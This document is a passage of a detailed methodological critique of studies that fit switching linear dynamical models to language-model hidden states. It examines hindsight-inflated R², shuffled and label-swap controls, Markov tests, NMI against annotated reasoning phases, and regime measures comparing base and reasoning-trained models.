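They also tested transfer between datasets, using one encoder trained on GSM8K. Rules fitted on one of GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro still beat a linear rule on the others. This is better evidence that the rules generalise, although the regime labels still came from the traces being scored. The transition tables for these datasets also had similarity scores of at least 0.85, but this is weaker evidence. On the same measure, two four-regime tables with persistences of 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining probability spread evenly, would score 0.84 even though regimes last three times as long under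 the second.

### The hindsight problem

A regime label can raise R² without improving prediction if the analyst assigns it after seeing the outcome. For example, in a series of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best forecast of the next value is always 0. If the analyst labels each step "up" when its value is positive and "down" when it is negative, the two labels have means of +0.80 and −0.80. Using these means as forecasts leaves an error variance of 0.36, so R² is 0.64 even though the data have no regimes and past values don't help predict the next one.

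Smoothed probabilities cause the same problem in a milder form. In the earlier example with rules A (x' = 0.9x) and B (x' = 0.5x + 2), the state is at 2 and rule B has a prior probability of 0.1. The proper forecast is

0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.92

The state then moves to 3.1, so the forecast was wrong by 1.18. This observation raises the probability of B to 0.76. Recomputing with the new weights gives 2.71, an error of only 0.39, but this is not a true forecast because the new weights depend on the observed state.

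The possible inflation depends on the number of dimensions. If four labels record the signs of two coordinates, they would explain only 3% of the noise across 40 equally noisy dimensions, but 13% across ten. If a linear rule leaves half of the variance unexplained, that 13% would appear as a gain of 0.06 in the fraction of variance explained. With 40 dimensions, hindsight could therefore produce the 38% reduction in the ablation table only if the errors were concentrated in a few directions. Four labels spaced along one direction can explain 88% of its variance, so that direction would have to hold about 43% of the error variance.

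These are upper limits, because we wouldn't expect EM to split exactly Gaussian noise in this way. Such a split is more likely when the errors are skewed or heavy-tailed.

### Which probabilities the scores use

Carson and Reisizadeh define the weights in their forecast as filtered probabilities but compute them with forward-backward inference. Their appendix uses the same symbol for smoothed probabilities.

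How much the smoothed probabilities inflate the gain depends on which move's regime they describe. If the code uses those for the regime behind the move being predicted, the outcome directly helps choose the rule. If it uses those for the regime behind the previous move, the outcome influences the weights only through the persistence of the regimes, and the inflation is smaller. The paper's description is consistent with either. Rerunning the forecasts with the forward pass alone would show how much of the gain remains.

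The reported log-likelihoods are probably better evidence than R², since the usual calculation scores each state from earlier states only. The fall from 155 to 78 would then be an improvement, but not necessarily in forecasting where the state goes. If the figures are per trace of four moves, which the paper does not specify, switching improves the log-likelihood by about 19 per move. Lowering the error variance from 0.42 to 0.26 in each of 40 dimensions would account for only about 10 of this. The rest would have to come from a better description of the noise, for example by combining regimes with narrow and wide noise.

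Harrasse and colleagues do not say how they turned their smoothed labels into forecasts when computing R², or whether they measured the gains on held-out traces.

### Gains over one linear rule, and shuffled traces

Harrasse and colleagues report how much the switching model improves R² over a single linear autoregression. As a control, they shuffled the sentences within each trace, kept the encoded states the same, and refitted the switching model.

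| Dataset and model | Base, real order | Base, shuffled | Reasoning-trained, real order | Reasoning-trained, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | +0.062 | −0.437 | +0.049 | −0.250 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 14B | +0.075 | −0.341 | +0.061 | −0.349 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | +0.088 | −0.165 | +0.039 | −0.166 |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | +0.072 | −0.225 | +0.035 | −0.229 |
| MATH, Qwen 14B | +0.068 | −0.217 | +0.064 | −0.220 |
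| MATH, Llama 8B | +0.116 | −0.047 | +0.042 | −0.233 |

The gains in the real order are modest. They are larger for the base model in every pair, averaging 0.080 for the base models and 0.048 for the reasoning models. If reasoning training made switching more important for the dynamics, one might expect the reasoning models to gain more.

The negative values on shuffled traces are hard to explain because a model with several rules can imitate a single rule by making them all equal, so a correctly weighted forecast should gain roughly nothing. Hindsight labels would produce a positive gain, as they do for pure noise. Applying the previous move's label to the next move would produce a large negative gain. In the noise example, forecasting this way gives an R² of −0.64.

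This may be what happened, since the printed formulas differ by one step in which move they assign to a label. In the real order, regimes usually last several steps, so the previous label is often still correct. Little of the positive gains would then come from hindsight, and they could be genuine, but the shuffled scores would make order look more important than it is.

Shuffling preserves the states in each trace, and therefore its topic, length and overall arrangement of points. If the regimes only distinguished one kind of problem from another, each trace would keep a single label and its segments would be just as long after shuffling. The control rules out this explanation, because the average segment for the reasoning-trained Qwen 14B on GSM8K shrank from 7.98 steps to 3.04. For the base Llama 8B on MATH, however, it shrank only from 3.91 to 3.71, so nearly all of that model's apparent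 persistence is independent of sentence order.

Shuffling destroys every kind of temporal order, so many processes without regimes would fail the same test, such as a state that drifts smoothly from the beginning of a solution to its end. Gupta and Kumar found that their inferred states did follow position in the text, as well as the syntactic type of the tokens. A regime that only marks the opening of a solution could still improve prediction.

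A stricter control would keep the temporal order that a single linear rule can explain. The analyst can simulate traces from that rule, with noise drawn from its observed prediction errors, and fit the switching model to them. These traces contain no switching, so any gain in prediction over the single rule is an artefact of the procedure.

### Random pairs and swapped labels

Harrasse and colleagues checked how training CEBRA on neighbouring sentences affects persistence by retraining the encoder on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace and fitting five regimes. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, persistence fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for base models and from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning-trained ones, so most of it evidently doesn't depend on pairing neighbouring sentences.

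But they report only persistence and the structure of the transition table for this control, not R², so we can't tell whether the predictive gains depend on the encoder's training. Random pairs from one trace still pull all of its states together, which makes the next state easier to predict from any other state in the trace.

In the label-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues keep the fitted rules fixed, permute which regime uses which rule, and average R² over 50 permutations. R² falls substantially in every model and dataset, and it falls more in later layers. They conclude that the regimes are distinct dynamical modes rather than spurious clusters.

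The noise example also passes this test. Assigning the labels "up" and "down" at random lowers R² from 0.64 to −0.64. Exchanging the two means throughout lowers it to −1.91, and the average of this and the original 0.64 is again −0.64. Passing the test shows that the rules differ and that the labels match the moves used to fit those rules, which is true of almost any clustering, including one based on the outcomes. A larger drop in R² in later layers may only mean that the fitted rules differ more there.

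Swapping labels changes the fitted model but not the language model's activations or text. A fall in R² therefore cannot show that the language model uses the regimes, although the paper's abstract presents the test as a causal intervention. A fairer test of the regimes' predictive value would refit the rules after permuting the labels, so that each set of labels has rules suited to it, and then compare forecasts made using only past data.

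### The Markov tests

A switching forecast also depends on the transition table, Π. To test the Markov assumption, Harrasse and colleagues measured the relative difference between the observed two-step table and Π², the two-step table a first-order chain implies. They then did the same for randomly permuted labels. For reasoning-trained models, the difference was usually smaller in the real sequences.

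Permuted labels are a poor comparison because they satisfy the Markov property too. When successive labels are independent, every row of Π is the same and Π² = Π, which is also the true two-step table, so any difference between Π² and the observed table is due to sampling error. The real sequences can still have a smaller relative difference, because the difference is divided by the size of the observed table, which is larger for persistent chains. With four equally common regimes, the size is 1 for independent labels and 1.37 at a persistence of 0.8. A better comparison would use sequences simulated from the fitted Π with the same lengths as the real ones. If the observed difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the first-order chain is inadequate.

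Their other test, which compares first-order and second-order chains by BIC, is more relevant, but BIC penalizes the second-order chain heavily here. With five regimes, that chain has 80 extra parameters, so with 2,000 labels it must raise the log-likelihood by 0.15 per label for BIC to favor it.

Both tests also use labels smoothed by a model that assumed a first-order chain, so the labels may look more Markovian than the underlying process is. A more direct test of whether the transition table is useful would compare the switching model's held-out likelihood with that of a mixture of the same rules that draws the regime afresh at every step. R² alone would not be enough, because the mixture could describe the noise well even though its average forecast is a single linear rule.

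### A minimum protocol

The analyst should use the same split by question as when choosing d, and should also choose K and estimate the rules using only the training questions.

For each test move, the forecast should use only earlier states. With regimes attached to the state at which a move arrives, it is

x̂_{t+1} = Σ_k p_{t+1}(k) (A_k x_t + b_k)

where the forward pass supplies p_{t+1}(k), the probability of regime k before the analyst sees x_{t+1}. There is a simple check for leaks. Deleting everything after x_t and running the code again must give exactly the same forecast.

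The following baselines should predict the same states on the same test questions.

| Baseline | What might explain a score as good as the switching model's |
|---|---|
| No change | The state moves slowly |
| One linear rule on x_t | One rule applies throughout |
| One linear rule on x_t, x_{t−1} and the step number | Recent direction or position in the text |
| A small neural network with the same inputs | Smooth nonlinear dynamics |

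The neural network is necessary because switching models can also approximate nonlinear dynamics, as *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes. In the earlier example x' = x²/10, with states near 0, 5 and 10, one linear rule has an R² of 0.92 and two rules can fit perfectly. This gain of 0.08 is as large as the gains Harrasse and colleagues report, even though the process never switches. Carson and Reisizadeh include a nonlinear baseline, a recurrent network, only in their study of misleading prompts.

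When regimes have different fixed points, forecasts over several steps show the benefit of switching more clearly than one-step forecasts. In the example with rules A and B, suppose the state is at 2 and rule B stays in force. The best single rule for that record, x' = 0.34x + 2.11, is wrong by 0.2 after one step and by 0.6 after three. A switching model that has identified B would stay close to the true state. The analyst can forecast by averaging many simulated continuations, then score the forecasts at, say, one, three and ten steps ahead. Traces with only four moves are too short for this test.

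Simulated traces also test the model as a whole. Carson and Reisizadeh write that simulations for their main corpus reproduce the sizes of the movements, the autocorrelations and the share of time in each regime, but they report no figures for the match. Fitting already pushes the model toward most of these quantities, so it would be more informative to compare quantities that the fit does not target, such as the distance between the first and last states of a trace or how often a trace returns to an earlier region. The comparison should include a one-regime simulation, since it may reproduce these untargeted quantities equally well. All simulations must also go through the same filter that removed small movements from the real data.

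## Checking regimes against reasoning phases

A switching model may forecast well even if none of its regimes corresponds to planning, calculating or checking. To test whether any do, the analyst has to label each sentence by its role in the solution and compare the labels with the regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh named their regimes after reasoning phases without making this comparison. Harrasse and colleagues made it, as did Gupta and Kumar, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions.

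### Annotating the phases

The analyst first writes a definition of each phase and tests it on traces left out of the comparison. A workable set of phases might be setting up the problem, planning, calculating, checking and stating the answer. The definitions need rules for ambiguous cases. For example, "So x = 4, but let me verify that" both states a conclusion and begins a check. The hidden state usually comes from the end of the sentence, so it would make sense to label this one by its last clause.

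Annotators should see the whole trace but not the regimes, because anyone who knows that sentences 12 to 18 share a regime will tend to find a common purpose in them. At least two people should label the same few hundred sentences independently. Raw agreement flatters them when one phase is very common, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose they agree on 80% of sentences, and each labels 70% of all sentences as calculating and 30% as checking. Then p_e = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and κ = 0.52, so they reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

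A language model can label the remaining sentences once the analyst has measured its kappa against the human labels. Label errors can greatly lower the NMI between regimes and labels. If two phases are equally common and the regimes follow them perfectly, random errors in 20% of the labels lower it from 1 to 0.28.

### From a table of counts to NMI

Suppose the analyst has 200 annotated sentences and a fit with two regimes.

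| | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Checking | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Mutual information measures how much one label reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p_ij log₂ [ p_ij / (p_i p_j) ]

where p_ij is the share of all sentences in row i and column j, and p_i and p_j are the shares of the whole row and the whole column. If the labels were independent, each cell would hold 25% of the sentences. The actual shares are 34% and 16%, so

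I = 2 × 0.34 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 2 × 0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.096 bits

A common version of NMI divides the mutual information by the average entropy of the two labelings, where entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Each label covers half of the sentences, so both entropies are 1 bit and the NMI is 0.096. NMI falls quickly as agreement weakens, so it is low here even though 68% of the sentences are on the table's diagonal. In a table of this kind, an NMI of 0.005 corresponds to 54% on the diagonal, compared with 50% by chance.

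### Agreement that comes from position alone

The picture changes when the analyst separates the sentences in the first half of each trace from those in the second half.

| | First half, regime 1 | First half, regime 2 | Second half, regime 1 | Second half, regime 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Checking | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Regime 1 covers 80% of the calculating sentences and 80% of the checking sentences in the first half of the trace, and 20% of each in the second half. Once we know which half a sentence is in, its regime gives no further information about its phase. The NMI of 0.096 arises only because calculating and regime 1 are both more common early in the trace. A label that marks only which half a sentence is in, without using the hidden states, would have an NMI of 0.28 with the phases.

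To control for position, the analyst can compute the mutual information separately within narrow bands of relative position and average the results, weighted by the number of sentences in each band. In the example, this gives zero. With real data it never gives exactly zero, because even independent labels agree slightly in a finite sample. For N independent sentences, K regimes, P phases and B bands, the expected excess is about

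(K − 1)(P − 1)B / 2N

in natural-log units. Five regimes, seven phases, ten bands and 8,000 sentences give 0.015, or an NMI of about 0.01. The true excess is larger because neighbouring sentences tend to share both labels. A safer way to estimate it is to pair each trace's phases with the regime sequence of another trace of similar length, which preserves both position and persistence, and to repeat this many times.

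Regimes can also match reasoning phases because of wording alone. A regime that responds to formulas will coincide with calculating, and one that responds to the word "Wait" will coincide with checking. To test for this, the analyst trains one classifier to predict the phase from position, sentence length, the share of digits and symbols, and the opening word, and a second classifier from the same features plus the regime probabilities. If the second does no better than the first on unseen questions, the regimes contain no phase information beyond these features.

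This control is severe because a sentence's wording is part of what makes it a check, so I would be wary of an analysis that reported only the controlled result. It helps to add a version without the opening word and to look separately at checks with no obvious opening marker.

### Names without annotation

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret their four regimes as phases such as "systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploratory variance, or even failure loops". They support this reading with plots showing how the errors of a single linear rule cluster, not with annotated sentences, and they do not match the names to particular clusters. As they write, the regime probabilities let an analyst associate regimes with behaviour in the text, but the names can't count as findings until someone makes that comparison.

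"Failure loops" is the least convincing of the four phases. A typical trace in Carson and Reisizadeh's main corpus has only four moves, which leaves little room for a loop. They also removed small moves before fitting. A language model that repeats a sentence returns to nearly the same hidden state, so this filter would probably delete many of the moves that belong to a loop.

Abbas named his three modes in advance. His model's only input is a grading model's scores, so its Backtrack mode might detect falling scores whether or not the text goes back to an earlier step.

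Calling a regime "checking", for example, implies that it contains most of the checks and that most of its sentences are checks. A simple test is to mix sentences from the regime with sentences from other regimes at similar positions and ask a reader who doesn't know the regime labels to pick out those that fit the name.

### Regimes that concentrate on self-checking

Harrasse and colleagues defined a set of reasoning stages by hand and had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assign one to each sentence of the GSM8K traces. They then calculated how each stage's sentences are distributed across the regimes. Their discussion covers seven stages, and the table shows where four of them are concentrated. The regime numbers are arbitrary and do not correspond across models.

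| Model | Uncertainty management | Self-checking | Final answer | Active computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | R1 | R1 | R0 | Not given |
| Qwen 1.5B | R1 (78%) | R1 (68%) | R3 | Not given |
| Qwen 14B | R0 | R4 | R2 | R3, with fact retrieval |

Planning and problem setup are spread more widely. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the regimes are clearly specialised by function. Chance is unlikely to explain why three separately fitted models show a similar pattern, but position and wording could explain it.

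The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how many sentences each regime covers. A share of 78% would be nearly four times the chance level if R1 covered 20% of all sentences in Qwen 1.5B, but only about one and a half times if it covered half.

Even if most uncertainty and self-checking sentences fell in R1, that would not make R1 a self-monitoring regime. If these sentences make up 10% of the total, 73% of them fall in R1, and R1 covers a quarter of all sentences, then only 29% of the sentences in R1 involve uncertainty or self-checking. The analyst needs the distribution of stages within each regime as well as the distribution of regimes within each stage.

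Position is an obvious explanation for the final answers, because any regime confined to the end of a trace would isolate them. Harrasse and colleagues describe a trace from a reasoning-trained model that starts in one cluster, passes through two other regimes and finishes in a compact terminal region. We would also expect this path if the regimes followed position. Self-checking could partly follow position too, because a model solving a short arithmetic problem usually has to calculate something before checking it.

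Another difficulty is that the annotating model labels sentences from their wording, which the hidden states also reflect, so a word like "Wait" could determine both the stage and the regime. Harrasse and colleagues do not report the annotating model's agreement with human annotators or any control for position or wording.

In Qwen 14B, uncertainty and verification fall in different regimes, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more specialised introspective machinery. However, Llama 8B has the same arrangement as Qwen 1.5B, despite being more than five times its size. The number of regimes may matter more than model size. For the reasoning-trained models on GSM8K, they report an average effective number of regimes of 6.6 for Qwen 14B, 4.8 for Qwen 1.5B and 4.4 for Llama 8B. If the stage analysis used similar numbers, Qwen 14B had more regimes to divide the sentences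 among.

They restricted the analysis to GSM8K because they considered regimes consistent across datasets. But in their comparison, MATH aligned less well with the other datasets, which they attribute to its longer and more complex reasoning. The stage results may therefore not extend to the problems Gupta and Kumar studied.

### Regimes with almost no relation to the phases

Gupta and Kumar found an NMI of at most 0.005 on 997 MATH traces, in all three of their experimental conditions and at every hyperparameter setting. Their abstract gives these figures but omits how they defined the phases, who labelled them, what counted as a step, and how many regimes and dimensions they used.

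They also tested whether the hidden states shift at phase boundaries. The largest reported difference was on the second principal component, where the averages differed by 0.293 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.293).

If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, this means they overlap by about 88%, and the best cut-off on this component would sort only 56% of cases correctly.

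The whole state can shift strongly even when one component shifts weakly. If 40 independent directions each had a shift of this size, a classifier that combined them would be right about 82% of the time. In an ordinary t-test, the p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ would correspond to between 230 and 460 boundaries, depending on the size of the comparison group. That is fewer than one boundary for every two traces, so the test may have covered only a subset of the data.

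Gupta and Kumar found no relation between the PCA directions and the directions that distinguish phases (Spearman ρ = −0.025, p = 0.78). They say this is why standard dimensionality reduction "systematically discards the phase signal". If ρ compares a ranking of directions by variance with a ranking by how well they separate phases, the p-value implies about 125 directions. Keeping the leading 40 would then retain about a third of the phase information on average, which is a substantial loss but no greater than from choosing 40 directions at random. PCA would discard it systematically only if the correlation were clearly negative. With 125 directions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.15, so a modest correlation either way remains possible.

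Gupta and Kumar conclude that the regimes capture position (χ² = 2,343) and the syntactic type of the tokens (χ² = 293) rather than phases. Both associations are statistically significant, but χ² grows with the number of observations, N, so it doesn't measure how strong they are. The mutual information is approximately χ²/2N in natural-log units. With 25 steps per trace and an average entropy of 1.2, the NMI would be about 0.04 for position and 0.005 for token type. The association with token type would then be no stronger than the upper limit for phases. With fewer steps, both associations would be stronger.

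The low NMI also limits how far position can explain the regimes. In the example with 200 sentences, regimes and phases both followed position fairly strongly, which alone gave an NMI of 0.096. Gupta and Kumar found an NMI of at most 0.005, so either their regimes or their phases probably follow position only weakly. It could plausibly be the phases, because a long solution may alternate between calculating and checking many times.

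### Why the results differ

Both groups studied the reasoning-trained Llama 8B, but nearly everything else about their comparisons was different or remains unclear.

| | Harrasse and colleagues | Gupta and Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH |
| Layer | Not stated for this analysis; 22 or 31 elsewhere | 16 |
| Reduced state | CEBRA | Probably PCA |
| Step | Sentence | Not stated |
| Phase labels | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not stated |
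| Statistic | Distribution of each phase over regimes | NMI |

The choice of statistic exaggerates the contrast. In the invented case above, where R1 held 73% of the uncertain and checking sentences, the NMI between R1 and these sentences is only 0.13, but that is still far above 0.005. The NMI would fall that low only if R1 covered more than 60% of all sentences. If the regimes in Harrasse and colleagues' analysis were reasonably balanced, the choice of statistic alone does not explain the difference between the two results.

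The difference between datasets could explain more of the disagreement between the studies. Solutions to GSM8K problems are short and tend to go from setup through calculation to an answer, so phases and regimes can agree just because both follow position. Longer MATH solutions return to the same phases repeatedly, so position produces less agreement there. Computing the position-controlled NMI on both datasets would test this explanation, and values near zero on both would mean that the studies agree.

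Layer and timing may also contribute. At the end of a sentence, the final layer holds information that the model uses to predict the next word. A regime at layer 31 may therefore reflect whether the next sentence will start with "Wait", and so match the next sentence's phase better than the current one's. This information may be less prominent at layer 16, halfway through the network. The analyst should compare the labels with the phases of the previous, current and next sentences, and choose the alignment using separate traces.

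Step size affects which distinctions the regimes capture. Gupta and Kumar's result on token types suggests that their steps may have been single tokens or small groups of tokens. If so, the state switches between formulas and prose far more often than between phases. Expectation-maximization favours the distinction that most improves the prediction of the next state. In 40 dimensions, lowering the error variance by 5% adds about 1.0 to the log-likelihood per step, while lowering it by 1% adds 0.2. A fit with few regimes would then separate formulas from prose even if the phases also had different dynamics.

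The encoder is harder to assess. Training CEBRA on neighbouring sentences could make slow changes such as reasoning phases more visible, but it would also emphasise slow changes in topic or position, and neither study separates these effects.

### Does failed recovery imply continuous reasoning?

Gupta and Kumar's negative result counts against fitting a switching model and reading its regimes as phases. It is much weaker evidence for their conclusion that reasoning is continuous.

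If they fitted the SLDS to PCA coordinates, as their explanation suggests, and PCA discards the phase signal, the SLDS would fail to recover phases whether the phases were discrete or continuous. The failure could help distinguish these cases only if the PCA coordinates retained the phase signal.

Ward, Lin and colleagues traced part of the tendency to backtrack in the same reasoning-trained Llama 8B to one direction that already exists in the base model's activations. Steering along this direction systematically induced backtracking. PCA could miss such a direction, because a direction can affect behavior without having much variance.

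Poor phase labels are another possible cause, although random mistakes are unlikely to be enough. With two equally common phases and regimes that match them perfectly, annotators would have to mislabel about 46% of the sentences to bring the NMI down to 0.005. A more serious possibility is that the annotation scheme divides reasoning in the wrong places. For example, the network might have one discrete state for working with equations and another for diagrams, and use both states during calculation and during checking. Those states would be real regimes unrelated to the annotated phases.

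The weak shift at boundaries is also ambiguous, because an abrupt change can look gradual when averaged over traces. If annotators place boundaries up to two sentences too early or too late, the average will show a slope over about five sentences. Individual traces are more informative, since an abrupt switch should split the states near a boundary into two groups with few in between, while a gradual change should leave many intermediate states.

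Finally, a claim that reasoning is continuous needs evidence that a continuous model predicts held-out traces better than the switching model does. The continuous model could be smooth and nonlinear, or linear with a slowly varying hidden quantity. Gupta and Kumar's abstract mentions no such comparison.

### Related evidence

Yu and colleagues grouped reasoning steps into clusters and fitted a first-order Markov chain to the sequence of clusters. They call the clusters semantically meaningful and report consistent paths across tasks and models, based on two-dimensional plots and simulated sequences. These results do not establish that reasoning has discrete phases, because a clustering algorithm divides even continuous data into groups, and a Markov chain can be fitted to any sequence of labels.

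 Their summary reports no comparison with annotated phases.

The Gram-matrix description of a step may also depend on the step's length. The matrix's eigenvalues sum to the total squared length of the token vectors, so without normalisation a step of 40 tokens has about twice the total of a step of 20. Clusters could then partly separate long steps from short ones. If solutions tended to open with long sentences and close with short ones, this would produce consistent paths across tasks.

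*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as structured movement through representation space, with linear signals of the phase. This description is consistent with either gradual change or discrete jumps between phases. A linear classifier can distinguish the beginning of a smooth path from its end, so being able to read the phase from a hidden state does not imply that the state jumps.

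The clearest abrupt change occurs where reasoning-trained models finish reasoning and begin the answer. DeepSeek's version of Llama 8B writes a closing marker at this point. On mathematical problems, its average hidden state, projected onto the direction that separates reasoning text from answer text, changes sign at the marker. The change is visible at layers 5, 15 and 25, one of which is next to the layer that Gupta and Kumar used. However, training taught the model to write the marker and to change its style afterwards. The shift is good evidence for two modes of output, but it doesn't show whether planning and checking are separate modes within the reasoning.

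In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) look for abrupt reversals of direction in the residual stream, which they call phase shifts and treat as signs of a reasoning error. This is in tension with their description of reasoning as continuous, unless reasoning is a mostly smooth process that occasionally jumps. Even then, a jump need not lead into a recurring regime with its own linear rule.

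### An experiment that could decide the dispute

The most useful experiment would run both pipelines on the same traces from the reasoning-trained Llama 8B solving GSM8K and MATH problems. It would treat sentences as steps, compare layers 16, 22 and 31, and reduce the hidden states with PCA and with CEBRA. A third reduction would add directions that a classifier learned from separate annotated traces, so that the reduced states are certain to contain the phase if it is linearly readable. Two annotators would label the phases without seeing the regimes.

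The analyst would then report NMI and the full table of counts, with and without controls for position and wording. If a match disappears when position is controlled for, the specialisation that Harrasse and colleagues report mostly reflects where sentences occur. If the match remains under CEBRA but not under PCA, the choice of dimensionality reduction explains much of the conflict.

It would also help to fit a separate linear rule to each annotated phase, instead of using expectation-maximization to find the phases. The comparison model would have a single rule for all phases, and both models would receive position and simple wording features as inputs. Both should use only the phase of the current sentence, since the phase of the next sentence is unknown when the forecast is made.

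| Result on held-out traces | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Separate rules predict no better than a single rule | The phases have no detectable dynamics of their own in this reduced state |
| Separate rules predict better, and the fitted regimes match the phases after the controls | The switching model recovers phases |
| Separate rules predict better, but the fitted regimes follow something else | The phases differ, but another distinction dominates the fit |
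| A smooth model predicts better than any switching model | The continuous account is preferable |

A negative result would still need a test that the procedure can detect real switches. The boundary between reasoning and answer is suitable for this because its location is known and the hidden states change sharply there. The analyst can include the answer text in some traces, remove the marker, and see whether a new regime begins at the first sentence of the answer. To find the smallest change the procedure can detect, the analyst can add an artificial shift to the hidden states during annotated checks and reduce its size until the regimes no longer follow it. If the procedure misses shifts as large as those that separate real phases, an NMI near zero is not evidence that the phases are continuous.

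## Comparing base and reasoning-trained models by their regimes

Regimes can be useful for comparing models even if they don't match reasoning phases. If reasoning training changes how the hidden states move from one sentence to the next, the fitted rules and switches may reflect that change even when nobody can say what the regimes represent. Harrasse and colleagues centre their paper on this comparison.

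### Four pairs and four measures

Each pair consists of a base model and a reasoning-trained model that started from it. DeepSeek trained the reasoning versions of Llama 8B, Qwen 14B and Qwen 1.5B, and the Qwen team trained QwQ-32B from Qwen 32B. This matching is a strength of the design because the models in each pair share a family and size. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* instead compares Qwen3-0.6B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which differ in family and by a factor of 13 in size.

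For every model and benchmark, Harrasse and colleagues select K by BIC, label the sentences, and compute four measures:

- The effective number of regimes is, in the tables, probably the average K that BIC selected.
- Persistence is the share of neighbouring sentences with the same label.
- Distance from uniform compares each row of the transition table Π with a row in which every entry is 1/K. It is the total variation distance, ½ Σ_j |Π_ij − 1/K|, averaged over the rows.
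- The spectral gap is 1 − |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of Π with the second-largest absolute value. The influence of the starting regime eventually shrinks by a factor of |λ₂| per step. It halves in about 2.5 sentences at a gap of 0.24, and in about 8 at a gap of 0.08.

The main table averages each measure over the four benchmarks. The arrows run from the base model to the reasoning-trained one.

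| Pair | Regimes | Persistence | Distance from uniform | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

On these averages, every measure except persistence moves in the same direction in all four pairs. The direction is less consistent across the 16 separate combinations of pair and benchmark.

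| Measure | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Distance from uniform | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral gap | 2 | 0 | 14 |

The number of regimes falls for Llama 8B on three of the four benchmarks, which contradicts the paper's claim that reasoning-trained models consistently select more regimes. Distance from uniform is the only measure that always rises, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence of "more differentiated transition structure".

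The sixteen-out-of-sixteen result is also weaker evidence than sixteen independent comparisons would be, because the benchmarks use the same four pairs of models and three of the reasoning-trained models learned from the same teacher model.

### What distance from uniform measures

The entries of a row sum to 1, and so do those of the uniform row. The entries above 1/K must therefore exceed it by as much in total as the others fall short of it, and the total variation distance is simply the total excess. If no off-diagonal entry exceeds 1/K, only the diagonal contributes, and the distance for regime i is Π_ii − 1/K. When the regimes are about equally common, the average over rows is

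distance from uniform = persistence − 1/K

This relation does not appear in the paper, but it can be checked against the published figures. For Qwen 1.5B on MATH, the base model has a persistence of 0.88 with two regimes, and the reasoning-trained model has a persistence of 0.75 with an average of 5.2 regimes. The formula gives distances of 0.88 − 1/2 = 0.38 and 0.75 − 1/5.2 = 0.56, and the reported distances are 0.38 and 0.57. The reasoning-trained model has the larger distance despite its lower persistence because it has more regimes.

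The formula reproduces 31 of the 32 distances in the per-benchmark table to within 0.03 and the remaining one to within 0.05. It also predicts a rise in all 16 comparisons. In these fits, distance from uniform therefore adds almost no information beyond persistence and K. Splitting the rise in distance into its two parts shows that the pairs changed in different ways.

| Pair | From persistence | From larger K | Reported rise |
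|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +0.12 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 1.5B | +0.01 | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ-32B | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

In the Llama 8B and 32B pairs, the reasoning-trained model had about as many regimes as the base model but stayed in them longer. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, it had more regimes but the same average persistence. A single measure that rises in both cases doesn't distinguish between these changes.

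The distance also has a ceiling of 1 − 1/K for K regimes, which is 0.50 for two regimes and 0.80 for five. With one regime, persistence is perfect and the distance is zero. Some fits to the base Qwen 1.5B on MMLU-Pro apparently had only one regime, as a table averaged over layers gives 1.6 regimes, a persistence of 0.94 and a distance of only 0.24.

"Differentiated" suggests that each regime has preferred successors. These would appear as off-diagonal entries above 1/K and would push the distance above persistence − 1/K. In the fits with K fixed at 5, the distance exceeds this value by an average of 0.05 for base models, with a maximum of 0.14, and by an average of less than 0.01 for reasoning-trained models. This weakly suggests that the base models had stronger preferences among successors, contrary to the paper's reading, although unequal regime sizes could also produce some of the excess.

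### What the spectral gap adds

The spectral gap can reflect structure that persistence and K do not capture. Suppose four regimes each have a persistence of 0.78. If the remaining 0.22 is spread evenly over the other three, the gap is 0.29. Now suppose the regimes form two pairs, and each regime switches to its partner with probability 0.18 and to each regime in the other pair with probability 0.02. Persistence is still 0.78 and the distance from uniform is still 0.53, but the gap is only 0.08 because a trace rarely moves between pairs.

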